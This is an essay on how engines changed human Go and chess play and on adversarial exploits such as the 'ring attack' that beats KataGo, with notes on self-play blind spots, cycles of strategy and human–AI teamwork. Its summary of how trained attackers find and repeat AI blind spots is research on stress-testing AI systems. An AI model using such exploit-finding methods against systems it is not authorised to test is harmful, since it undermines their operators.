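The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, which the researchers had not expected. It then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other strong programs appeared in 2017. The estimates hold the individual player constant, so stronger newcomers alone don't explain the rise. On nearly all moves, players lost about 0.6 percentage points less win probability than before. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if these gains add up, they total about 18 percentage points by move 60 against an opponent who has not improved.

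The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. The earlier this move came, the higher the game scored for novelty, with 50 for move 10 and 40 for move 20. New sequences should appear later in games as the record of past games grows, and they generally did. After 2016, however, they began to appear earlier.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but two other studies of Go, described in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), make it more likely. In one, the quality of play stayed level until a free engine of the new type came out in early 2017, about a year after AlphaGo's win. Practice with a program explains this better than inspiration from watching one. In the other, players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly,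 while players with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time for Go, but this is still the best evidence that the programs helped players improve.

### Copying or exploration

Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore, and that exploring improved their play. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, new moves improved by about 1.1 points, almost twice as much as other moves, but were still 0.09 points worse on average.

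New moves can't directly account for much of the overall gain. Each game has only one first new move, so an additional improvement of about 0.5 points on that move raises the average over 60 moves by less than 0.01 points. To explain more of the gain, exploration would have to work indirectly, for example by teaching players to judge unfamiliar positions. The researchers leave open whether novelty caused the better play.

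Memorization is a simpler explanation, and Shin and colleagues tested it. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality rose similarly among the other 60%. Quality also rose on moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Players improved even on the move right after an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorized line would no longer help.

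Two tests suggest that the rise in novelty did not come merely from people copying programs. The rise appeared even among new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from computer games to the record, as if programs had played them before 2016. Many copied moves should then no longer have counted as new, but the rise hardly changed.

These results make it unlikely that players simply copied whole openings, but players could still have memorized parts of them. A player can use a memorized corner sequence on a board that is otherwise new, as Shin Jin-seo did against KataGo in a sequence that lasted until move 53. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or the first choice of another program. The 600,000 added moves amount to only 10,000 openings, and professionals may have seen many others in private study. The improvement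 probably came from both memorized sequences and better judgment, though the proportions are unknown.

Quality was still higher in 2021, when the data end. In the study that dated the change to 2017, the gain leveled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. The burst of experimentation was also short. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyzed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Moves 3 to 5 followed the same pattern. Experiments may have continued later in the game, which this analysis doesn't cover.

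### Chess computers as training partners

Chess players had started learning from machines decades earlier, when the machines were still weaker than the best humans. Shops in Western Europe sold chess computers from 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get one until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference to measure the effect of the machines, comparing about 20,000 players from the two regions in more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

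Players in the two regions progressed similarly before 1977. Western players then improved faster until 1989, and the difference disappeared once players in both regions had access to chess computers. Access raised ratings by about 11 points on average. By the Elo formula, an 11-point lead raises a player's expected score from 50% to 51.6%. The researchers knew which players lived where chess computers were sold, but not which players owned one, so the effect on those who practiced with one was probably larger.

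Several details suggest that players improved by practicing against the computers. Early chess computers always opened the same way when they had White, so they were better opponents for a human playing White. Western players improved more with White than with Black. Players who had few tournaments nearby benefited more, presumably because they had fewer human opponents to practice against. Only players weaker than the best machines of the time benefited.

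Players with access to computers for practice, however, became worse at exploiting their opponents' blunders. They saw fewer careless mistakes in training because computers, unlike human practice partners, don't get tired and make them. A player can therefore move closer to an engine's standard while losing some of the skill needed to beat people.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, found no more reshuffling of ranks in classical chess than before the Covid pandemic, and no general widening of the spread in ratings. They interpret this as a sign that players at all levels adopted the new technology and that lower-rated players gained more from it.

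### Move accuracy among the best players

Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to score over 11.6 million moves from elite chess tournament games played between 1985 and 2021. The sample included the 20 highest-rated players of each year, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65, together with their opponents. It left out the first ten moves of each game, which such players know by heart, and everything after move 60.

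The best chess players' accuracy stayed roughly level until the mid-1990s, then rose until the early 2010s, when it stopped improving. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice grew by only about two percentage points. An earlier study of world champions and their opponents found a rise of more than eight points over the same period, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on whose games the researchers include.

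Juniors improved more suddenly, with a jump in accuracy around 1999, when strong engines and large game databases had become available on home computers. Players also became grandmasters at younger ages. Bobby Fischer's record of 15 years and 6 months, set in 1958, lasted until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. Engines don't explain all of this improvement, because the internet gave young players stronger opponents and more games to study during the same period.

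Self-taught engines had no visible effect on top players' accuracy. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero in 2019 and began to sacrifice material more often for long-term advantages. He went unbeaten in 125 games between 2018 and 2020. But his accuracy had peaked around 2012 and 2013 and stayed slightly below that peak even in the best years of the unbeaten run.

The contrast with Go may come from the strength of the programs players already had. Bilalić and colleagues point out that chess engines were already about 200 rating points stronger than the best humans when self-taught engines arrived, so chess players had been learning from superior opponents for years. Go players went from programs much weaker than themselves to much stronger ones within a short time.

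The accuracy figures may understate how much players have improved. Stronger opponents create harder problems, so a player who improves can still make as many mistakes as before. Top players' accuracy also fell in 2020 and 2021, and the researchers think shorter time limits and the move to online play from home during the pandemic may be why.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Human improvement in chess has at most slowed the growth of the engines' lead. The highest human rating rose from 2720 in 1985 to 2872 in 2013, or about 5 points a year, and was no higher in 2019. Engines gained 45 to 50 points a year against other engines for much of that time. By these figures, the best humans offset about a tenth of the engines' progress until 2013 and none of it afterwards. Human and engine ratings come from separate pools, but human accuracy has been level since the early 2010s, which also suggests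 that the best players stopped improving.

Whether Go professionals have narrowed the gap with the programs depends on which program is used for comparison. Professionals lose less per move by KataGo's standard than they did in 2016, so they are probably closer to any program that has not changed since then. But the programs have also kept improving, and the evidence so far supports a gap that is growing more slowly rather than shrinking. Shin Jin-seo's break-even handicap was two stones in 2026, but there is no 2017 figure to compare it with because AlphaGo never gave Ke Jie a handicap. Professionals could measure their improvement by playing an unchanged copy of an early open-source program, such as Leela Zero, at different handicaps.

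### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Players usually learn from an engine by asking for its move in a position and working out the reason themselves. They may miss ideas they have no reason to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero's network and teach them to four grandmasters.

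The network turns each position into thousands of internal values. The researchers represent a concept as a list of weights, *v*, that combines these values into one number. To find a concept, they compare a line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines that it considered and rejected. They look for weights that satisfy

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the internal values along the chosen and rejected lines. If AlphaZero chose a line because it made a rook more active, for example, the weights might measure the rook's activity. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many lists of weights can meet these conditions, so the researchers take the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

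Researchers searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions are more likely to involve ideas that the program learned late in training. Two filters then removed most of the candidate concepts.

The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only concepts whose weights could be reproduced better with patterns from AlphaZero's own games than with patterns from grandmaster games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

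One of the resulting puzzles shows how small the difference between a human plan and AlphaZero's can be. A grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, then retreated it to e3 after Black attacked it by moving a pawn to h6. The pawn on h6 left Black's king weaker. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

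All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles and solved a new set, all without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
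| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, got worse on two and stayed the same on three. If the lessons had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but its counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts, so the gain is less certain than the paper suggests.

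The experiment also had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions before solving the second set. The researchers did make that comparison for the program, which improved much more when it learned from examples of a concept than from random AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odder moves, although they think players this strong are less susceptible to this.

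A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters attempted the second set of puzzles soon after the lessons, in the same experiment, and nobody tested whether they later used the ideas in their own games. The researchers call the result a proof of concept. It suggests that the best human players can learn some of what AlphaZero learned, but it doesn't show how many rating points they would gain.

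### Whether openings are converging

Players who learn from the same programs may start to play alike. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) grouped users of the chess site Lichess by how much computer feedback they had received on their games. It measured the diversity of their openings as one minus the Gini coefficient, so the score falls when a few openings account for most games. Groups with more feedback used less diverse openings, with a correlation of −0.59. The correlation alone doesn't show that feedback narrowed anyone's choices, because the people who analyze the most games may also differ in strength or ambition.

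Access to early chess computers may have had the opposite effect. *Where AI Is A Game Changer*, apparently an earlier account of Gaessler and Piezunka's research, reports that players with access used more diverse moves and tried new strategies in important games. This finding isn't in the abstract of the published paper, so it deserves less weight.

In Go, human moves are becoming more like those of programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement increased over the centuries, then rose steeply from 2017, when such programs became public.

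Go openings had narrowed before the strong programs appeared. Beheim counted 256 combinations of first and second moves in the whole record, treating mirror images and rotations as the same. Eight of them account for 90% of games. Diversity was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and rose moderately after the programs arrived. No new family of openings appeared, and one of the most popular families lost some of the variety it had gained in the internet era.

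Beheim links the long decline in diversity to how players are organized. Diversity was higher when players belonged to many small groups and lower once they joined a few large ones, where everyone can quickly adopt the same idea. He also notes that in both chess and Go, programs trained without human games arrived at many of the openings people already used. Some convergence may therefore mean that human players had already found good moves.

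### Memorized preparation and random starting positions

Engines make memorizing openings more rewarding, because a player can check an opening at home and then play it from memory. The opponent may have to solve the same problems at the board with the clock running. Correspondence players also prepare with engines, but their opponents can consult engines during the game, so a surprise is worth less.

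Random starting positions remove most of this advantage. In Chess960, which Bobby Fischer introduced in 1996, both sides start with the same random arrangement of back-row pieces. Each player's bishops must stand on squares of opposite colors, and the king must stand between the rooks.

The bishops can go on 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of squares. That leaves six squares for the queen and then ten ways to place the knights. The king and rooks fill the last three squares in the only permitted order, so there are

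16 × 6 × 10 = 960 arrangements.

Chess960 has 960 possible starting arrangements, so a player who spent 960 hours on opening study would have one hour for each, far too little to memorize long variations. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) held its first official Chess960 world championship in 2019.

Random starting positions make games between people depend less on memory, but they don't help people against engines. People can no longer use their years of experience with standard openings, while an engine can calculate from an unfamiliar position as easily as from a familiar one.

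## Whether continued human wins reveal unexplored strategy

The ring attack showed that the best Go engines had missed a kind of play that people could learn. Most other human successes against stronger programs have simpler explanations than unexplored strategy.

| Game | Crossover | Last known human win in an even game | Break-even handicap in 2026 | Draws | Known blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
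| Checkers | 1994–96 | Lafferty, 1994 | not measured | 33 of 39 games in Tinsley's 1992 match | none from the starting position (solved) |
| Othello | 1997 or earlier | none in the 1997 matches | not measured | rare | none from the starting position (solved) |
| Chess | about 2003–06 | Ponomariov, 2005 (slow); Nakamura, 2008 (blitz) | a rook for a player rated about 2400 (slow); queen for knight for a top player (blitz) | up to 84% between top engines | fortresses and composed puzzles |
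| Go | 2016–17 | Lee Sedol, 2016; Pelrine, by 2024, with the ring attack | about 2 stones for Shin (slow); 4 or 5 for lower-ranked professionals (fast) | none | closed rings, the gift attack |

In checkers, chess and Go, the last known human win in ordinary slow play came within about two years of the crossover. Serious matches on equal terms also stopped around then, so nobody knows how many more games people would have won. Almost all later successes relied on a head start, an engine's help or the ring attack.

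### What a human win proves

The argument for unexplored strategy is that if players who are weaker overall keep beating a program, the program must have missed good strategies.

A human win does not by itself reveal unexplored strategy. Perfect play leads to a draw in checkers, and probably in chess, so a program that loses at either game has made at least one losing mistake. Komi rules out draws in Go, so perfect play must win for one color, and a program playing the other color can lose without making a mistake. A program that gives a handicap can also lose this way.

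Human wins reveal unexplored strategy only if a kind of play beats the program repeatedly because the program misjudges the resulting positions. A single loss isn't enough, since an engine may handle a kind of position well and still miscalculate once in a hundred games.

Human success has at least three other possible causes. One is a modest rating gap, in which case the weaker side should win about as often as the ratings predict, in all kinds of positions, and less often as the gap grows. For a gap of 200 points, Berg's equation predicts roughly 3 wins and 12 draws for the weaker side in 36 games. In the 36 main match games of 2004 to 2006, the humans had 2 wins and 16 draws, so a gap of that size would be enough to explain their total score.

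In a game that tends toward draws, the weaker side can keep scoring points for a long time without winning. If the program's settings are making it play worse, changing them should make it lose less often against the same opponent at the same handicap.

If the program has a blind spot, the wins should instead come from one kind of position, other players should be able to repeat them, and extra search should help the program only a little. The winner might even lose to people the program beats easily. Only this pattern directly shows unexplored strategy, because a program that had studied every kind of position could still lose for the other reasons.

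### Applying the test to each game

Draws and a small gap in strength explain the checkers results. Chinook made losing mistakes, such as its tenth move against Tinsley in 1990, but a deep enough search would have corrected that one. In Othello, there are no human wins to explain.

A modest gap in strength between humans and engines explains the overall chess scores before 2007, but not every game. Kasparov's win over X3D Fritz in 2003 is consistent with a blind spot, because engines of that period commonly misjudged locked positions. That game is weak evidence about current engines, which use learned evaluations and search far more deeply.

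Human wins at odds don't reveal missed strategy in normal chess, because the engine starts from a position that is probably lost. Jon Edwards's correspondence win over Carlos Cruzado Duenas is better evidence, though it is only one game. He won with a rook move that the engines of the time ranked below castling.

The two-stone handicap and KataGo's settings could explain Shin Jin-seo's two wins in 2026 even if KataGo has no blind spot. In his interview with Lantz, Nate Morse says Shin has sometimes called KataGo's recommended move an error when commenting on his own games. If Shin is right, a human can see some of KataGo's mistakes, but Morse thinks such errors usually make very little difference.

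Pelrine's wins fit every part of the blind-spot pattern. He won 14 of 15 games against a program on the KGS server, a result that a player rated 400 points below the program would match less than once in a trillion attempts. Other people could repeat the method, extra search gave KataGo only limited protection against it, and the attacking program that discovered it loses to novices.

### Why an absence of human wins proves little

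A lack of human wins doesn't show that a program has explored the game, either. Nobody is known to have used the ring attack against KataGo for about three years after its release, so its record against people in that period looked the same as it would have without the weakness the attack exploits.

Wang and colleagues point out that self-play usually uncovers the easy exploits and teaches a program to avoid them. The exploits that remain are ones the program's usual opponents rarely find.

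People are also limited to strategies they can understand. Morse believes that KataGo misjudges many other patterns and sees no reason why these should be easy for humans to follow. He thinks the ring attack became famous because it happened to be simple. A person might never beat KataGo by exploiting a weakness that requires 40 exact moves.

Researchers measure this kind of weakness by a program's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against it than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for Go. A successful attack establishes a minimum, but failing to find one does not show that exploitability is small. Wang and colleagues cite work by Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a copy of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when it didn't search and 65% when it examined 800 positions per move. With 800 positions per move, the program was at least as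 strong as one of the top 200 professionals.

### Cycles at different levels of strength

The ring attack also bears on whether strategies that beat one another in cycles, as in rock–paper–scissors, become rarer as play improves. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that they do. They define a strategy as a complete rule for choosing a move in every position. They picture all of a game's strategies arranged by strength, with the strongest at the top. The width at each height represents how many strategies beat one another in cycles.

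In this picture, the shape formed by a game's strategies is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest at medium strength, where many styles each beat some rivals and lose to others, and narrows again toward the top, where results depend more on skill than on style.

The argument includes a proof that very long cycles exist. Suppose each player uses the first moves to spell out an identification number while either side can still win. Each player then reads the other's number and looks up in a shared table who is supposed to win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can contain a cycle that runs through every number.

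If each player can send *n* bits of information before the result is settled, such a cycle can include 2ⁿ strategies. In tic-tac-toe, *n* is about 5.6, enough for 47 strategies. In Go, *n* is at least 1,000, so there is a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, a number with 302 digits. Nobody who wanted to win would play this way, so the proof doesn't show how common cycles are among sensible players.

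Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players for each of several games, using search programs that differed in depth and random choices. Some of the players tried to lose. For each game, they looked for a mixture of players that no single player could beat on average. They put the members of this mixture in one cluster, removed them, and did the same with the rest. A large cluster means that many players of similar strength beat one another in cycles.

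The clusters were largest at middling strength in every real game tested. However, the Go tests used a 3×3 board, and even there no single player emerged as the best. We can learn little from these results about top players on a 19×19 board.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found a similar shape in human chess games, and *JiangJun* (2023) found the most cycles at middling ratings in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. But very strong players are rare, and that alone might make the clusters near the top look small.

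Wang and colleagues present their attack as evidence against the idea that comparisons between strong Go players are mostly free of cycles. KataGo beats a professional, the attacker beats KataGo, and the professional would presumably beat the attacker, since even novices do. The clustering method puts all three in the same cluster because the mixture that nobody can beat uses each of them about a third of the time. A novice added to the group falls into a lower cluster than the attacker, despite beating it.

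A perfect player would form a cluster above these three. A narrow top is therefore consistent with this example only if KataGo is some way below it. Czarnecki and colleagues may be right about the game, and KataGo's high rating may make it seem closer to the top than it is.

Repeated attack and defense produced some lasting progress. When Tseng and colleagues trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds, each new attacker could generally still beat the older defenders, and each new defender could beat the older attackers. The results form a cycle only when the comparison includes ordinary players.

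The spinning-top model also suggests a reason to train against several opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a group with the weakest player that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled through the same strategies, but a group large enough to cover the main styles nearly always reached the best strategy available.

### A team of different AlphaZero players

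Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested whether a varied team would find chess ideas that a single AlphaZero missed. The team's ten players shared one network, and a label in the input selected the player. One player trained only to win, while the other nine also earned a reward for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The reward fell to zero at a chosen distance and became a penalty beyond it, so that players did not become different at the expense of playing well.

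The players developed different habits. Some castled earlier than others, and one usually moved a bishop to the side of the board behind an advanced g-pawn. Together they trained on the same number of games as the single AlphaZero they were compared with.

The researchers first examined why a single AlphaZero fails at puzzles composed to trick computers. One group contained long puzzles, and another contained fortresses and positions devised by the physicist Roger Penrose. In Penrose's original position, White can draw by moving the king only to light squares. AlphaZero's network evaluated the position as a win for White, but after a search the program evaluated it as a loss.

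The table gives the share of positions that a smaller version of AlphaZero solved when it could examine a million positions per move.

| Training | Long puzzles | Fortresses and Penrose positions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary self-play | 12% | 4% |
| self-play also started from the puzzle positions | 76% | 96% |
| the same, with additional exploration | 94% | 100% |

The researchers gave AlphaZero the positions but not the solutions, so its success shows that it could learn to play them but that its normal training games had not taught it how. What it learned carried over to similar positions. When it trained on a random part of the fortress group, it solved 88% of the rest, but when it trained on one Penrose position and faced a different one, it solved only 12%.

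These results include no human wins, but they still show that some strategy was unexplored. They also show that AlphaZero's strength in normal games did not reliably predict how well it handled positions it seldom reached.

Variety among the players helped, though less than practice on the puzzles themselves. Zahavy and colleagues let every player on the team examine 100 million positions, then used the players' own evaluations to choose whose move to play. On 200 hard puzzles collected by computer chess enthusiasts, the team solved about 9% more than its main player. When someone who knew the answers chose the player instead, the gain was about 16%.

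On the fortress group, this method of choosing a player gave no measurable gain. Choosing with the answers known would have gained about 4%, so some players solved positions that the main player didn't, but the method couldn't reliably identify which player to use. The team did solve two especially difficult Penrose positions without training on them.

In games against the single AlphaZero, the team's main player scored 54%, a lead of about 30 rating points. Choosing a different player for each opening raised the score to 57%, a lead of 50 points. The games began from 74 openings that favored one side, and each program had only about a tenth of a second per move. The researchers chose the player for each opening using results from other games with that opening against the same opponent, so some of the 50-point lead came from already knowing how each player did against it.

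Variety increased the number of solved puzzles most when each player examined 625 positions per move, close to the 400 used in training. One possible explanation comes from the spinning-top model, in which higher levels of play should leave less room for different styles. Zahavy and colleagues also suggest that the players had learned to differ only at the search depth they trained with.

A few dozen rating points is a small gain compared with the effect of the ring attack. One reason may be that a Go player can build a ring in almost any game, whereas nobody knows how to steer a leading chess engine into a fortress it misjudges. A participant in the forum discussion *Can Humans Evolve to Beat the Engines* argues that this is impossible because people have already analyzed all the relevant openings, and has offered a prize for a winning line for White. The prize is the wrong test because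 an exploit only has to work against the engine being attacked, not against every defense, which would prove that chess isn't a draw.

### Estimates of the distance to perfect play

Draw rates suggest that the best chess engines play nearly perfectly. In recent correspondence finals, the true rate of decisive games is probably below 1.5%, so a team loses less than 0.75% of its games on average. If a team lost no more often than that to a perfect opponent, the opponent would be rated less than three points higher.

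This estimate can be far too low, because a drawn game may include losing mistakes that the opponent failed to punish. If a perfect opponent won ten times as often as these teams beat one another, it would lead by about 26 points. If it could also reach positions that all current engines misjudge, its lead could be much larger.

Zahavy and colleagues doubt that engines are near perfect play, because the leading ones still get stronger with every season of the main engine tournament. They also note that AlphaZero's network is about 1,000 rating points weaker when it chooses moves without search, which means that much of the program's strength comes from search. Both observations are compatible with very high draw rates. Engine tournaments use openings that favor one side, which gives a better engine more chances to win. An engine can keep improving in those positions even if it no longer loses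 from the normal starting position.

In Go, Morse thinks that KataGo is within one full stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, and possibly within 7 or 8 points. He bases this on how little separates the top programs when they play one another. In a game between two copies of KataGo, he says, a typical mistake loses about a tenth of a point.

If Morse's more cautious figure is right and KataGo loses 14 points over 120 of its own moves, it loses about 0.12 points per move. Shin fell behind KataGo at nearly that rate in the second game of their match, so KataGo could be about as far from perfect play as Shin was from KataGo in that game.

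Small margins in self-play are weak evidence for such an estimate. If two players lose *e*₁ and *e*₂ points to mistakes over a game, the first player's result differs from the result of perfect play by

*e*₂ − *e*₁.

Two copies of KataGo that each lose 2 points through mistakes get the same final score as two copies that each lose 20. The margins would vary more if large mistakes happened at random, but mistakes that both copies make equally often cancel out on average. The figure of a tenth of a point per mistake has the same problem, because it comes from KataGo's own evaluation.

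Husna and Müller used a more informative, independent standard when they compared KataGo with perfect play in endgames. Its mistakes there probably lost it few points, which fits Morse's estimate, but those endgames cover only a tiny part of Go.

Morse also limits his estimate to a perfect player who doesn't know which positions KataGo gets wrong. Such a player might win by less than 14 points. An opponent who does know can win by capturing a ring worth 80 points or more, even while playing badly elsewhere. KataGo's distance from perfect play is therefore a poor measure of how many points it could lose by.

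### How shared blind spots escape notice

Suppose two programs both rate a vulnerable ring as safe. Its owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it, so their results will not reveal the mistake, however many games they play.

Games between different programs, like games between copies of the same one, could fail to reveal a weakness they share. Wang and colleagues list successful human attacks on KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A tournament among those five would have ranked them by their other strengths and weaknesses. The margins could have been tiny while every program had a weakness that an amateur could learn to exploit.

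Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play can also preserve the mistake, because it rarely tries attacks that the program rates as likely to fail. In theory, idealized forms of self-play eventually reach a strategy that nobody can exploit, but KataGo's training had not reached one after the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics card.

The same problem weakens the evidence from correspondence chess. Opposing teams often consult the same few engines, so a position that all of them evaluate wrongly could end in a draw without anyone noticing the error. Players can look for unusual plans, but they will mostly find plans that people understand. Wang and colleagues propose trying their method in other games. An attacker trained against one leading chess engine for as long as the Go attackers trained against KataGo would be a better test of whether those draws hide errors than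 another final between teams using similar engines.

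## What the record of games implies for other work

Many people use the history of chess to forecast how AI will change other work. They expect people to do a task better than machines at first, then teams of people and machines to do better than either alone, and finally machines to need no human help. Chess roughly followed this pattern, but most other work has less definite rules and results. Experiments with recent AI systems also suggest that teams often do worse than the AI would alone.

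### Three stages of work with machines

Let *H*, *M* and *T* stand for how well a person, a machine and a team of the two do the same task. The task is in the team stage if

*T* > *H* and *T* > *M*.

A task is in the machine stage if the machine alone does better than an unassisted person and at least as well as a team of person and machine. The team can beat the unassisted person in both stages, so a study that only compares people with and without AI can't show which stage a task has reached.

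In chess, human-computer teams seem to have lost their advantage over computers alone roughly a decade earlier in live games than in correspondence play, where players have far more time. A similar forecast for software or medicine is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much time and computing power each side has.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the same pattern to science. It predicts that AI systems will first take over well-defined parts of the work while people choose the questions and interpret the results, and that AI systems will later take over some of those tasks too. Human contributions that once improved the results may then make no difference or make them worse. People might still keep the right to approve hazardous experiments, but for safety rather than to improve the results.

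The team stage, when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, may also never happen. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person whose knowledge partly overlaps with an AI's. The person neglects the overlap and so gives the AI's advice too much weight. Weak advice can then do more harm than good, and once the AI is strong enough, it is better to leave the person out. The team can beat both only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. When the overlap is less than half, the team beats both at every level of AI ability up to replacement. As the overlap grows, the range of AI ability in which the team wins narrows and eventually disappears.

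Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that the team stage in software may be brief. However, Fortune (2026) reports that in May he also invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest component limits the speed of a whole system. If AI takes over a fraction *p* of a job and does that part *s* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

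1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 90% of a job ten times as fast as people, the whole job goes about five times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could not speed it up more than tenfold, because people would still need the same time for the remaining 10%.

An engine can choose every move in a chess game, so no part of the game needs a person. A programmer has to do more than write code, such as finding out what the customer wants and deciding whether the finished program provides it. These tasks could keep people necessary long after AI writes better code than they do. But Amdahl's law doesn't determine how large the human share of the work is or how long it will last, so the period in which people and AI work together could still be brief if AI soon learns to do those tasks too.

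### How long programs took to cross the human range

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to progress from the level of a human beginner, in 1957, to above the best human, in 2006. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that the same progress in Go took more than 30 years, ending in 2017. Checkers also took over 30 years, according to AI Impacts (2020), but image classification took only three years to progress from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that programs took about 21 years to progress from beginner to high professional level in that computer game.

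The starting dates are rough. The chess date comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which rates a 1957 program at about 800 without giving a source. The Go date relies on informed guesses, because early programs rarely played in rated tournaments.

The chess estimate is long mainly because it covers a wide range of players. A rise from 800 to 2902 in 49 years is about 43 rating points a year. At that rate, getting from 2200, which AI Impacts cites as professional level, to the highest human rating of 2882 would take 16 years. In Go, programs took less than eight years to go from needing a nine-stone handicap against a professional to needing none. These shorter periods are therefore more relevant to predicting when AI will compete with experts.

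Engines also kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best humans. This suggests that progress in other fields need not slow down when a system reaches human level. In a field where perfect performance is only slightly better than the best human performance, as in checkers, there would be less room to improve.

The time programs took to cross the human range in games is a poor guide to how quickly another field will change. The estimates range from three years to 49, and they depend on the computers and methods available at the time. A chess program of 1957 also started with almost no knowledge of the game, whereas a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) already has some knowledge of most fields before anyone trains it for a particular job. The estimates don't measure the length of the team stage either. Chess programs needed decades to cross the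 human range, but teams in live games may have had an advantage for only a few years.

### Features of games that other work lacks

Four features of board games helped the machines. The rules are fixed, programs can easily practice by playing themselves, every game has a clear result, and both sides normally start with equal resources. Other kinds of work share these features only in part.

| | Programming | Mathematics | Forecasting | Research |
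|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | for the language, but not for what users want | for formal proofs | for settling a question, but the world changes | few |
| Cheap practice | where automatic tests exist | where a computer can check proofs | only on past questions | limited by the cost of experiments |
| Clear result | partly | for a proof, but not for its importance | yes, but late | often disputed |
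| Equal resources | rarely | nearly, for pen-and-paper problems | rarely | rarely |

Programming and mathematics come closest to games because a computer can check many answers without human help. An AI system can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass. But the check covers only what somebody has written down. A program can pass every test and still do something its user didn't want. A computer can verify each step of a formal proof, but it can't verify that the theorem was worth proving.

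Forecasting has clear results, but each one carries little information. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance isn't necessarily wrong if it doesn't happen. Distinguishing a true rate of 70% from one of 60% takes the outcomes of about 80 such questions, and the forecaster may have to wait months for them. Practice on past questions is faster, but an AI system must not have learned the answers during training.

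Research is the kind of work least like a game. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes AI research as a chain of steps, including designing improvements, testing them at scale and catching errors, and a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. The company's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase doesn't measure what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) contributed. A match between game engines avoids this problem by giving both sides the same hardware.

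### Experiments on human–AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best evidence on the earlier AI systems. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread. Teams of humans and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

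The result depended mostly on which side was stronger:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better side alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Person better than AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | 0.19 |

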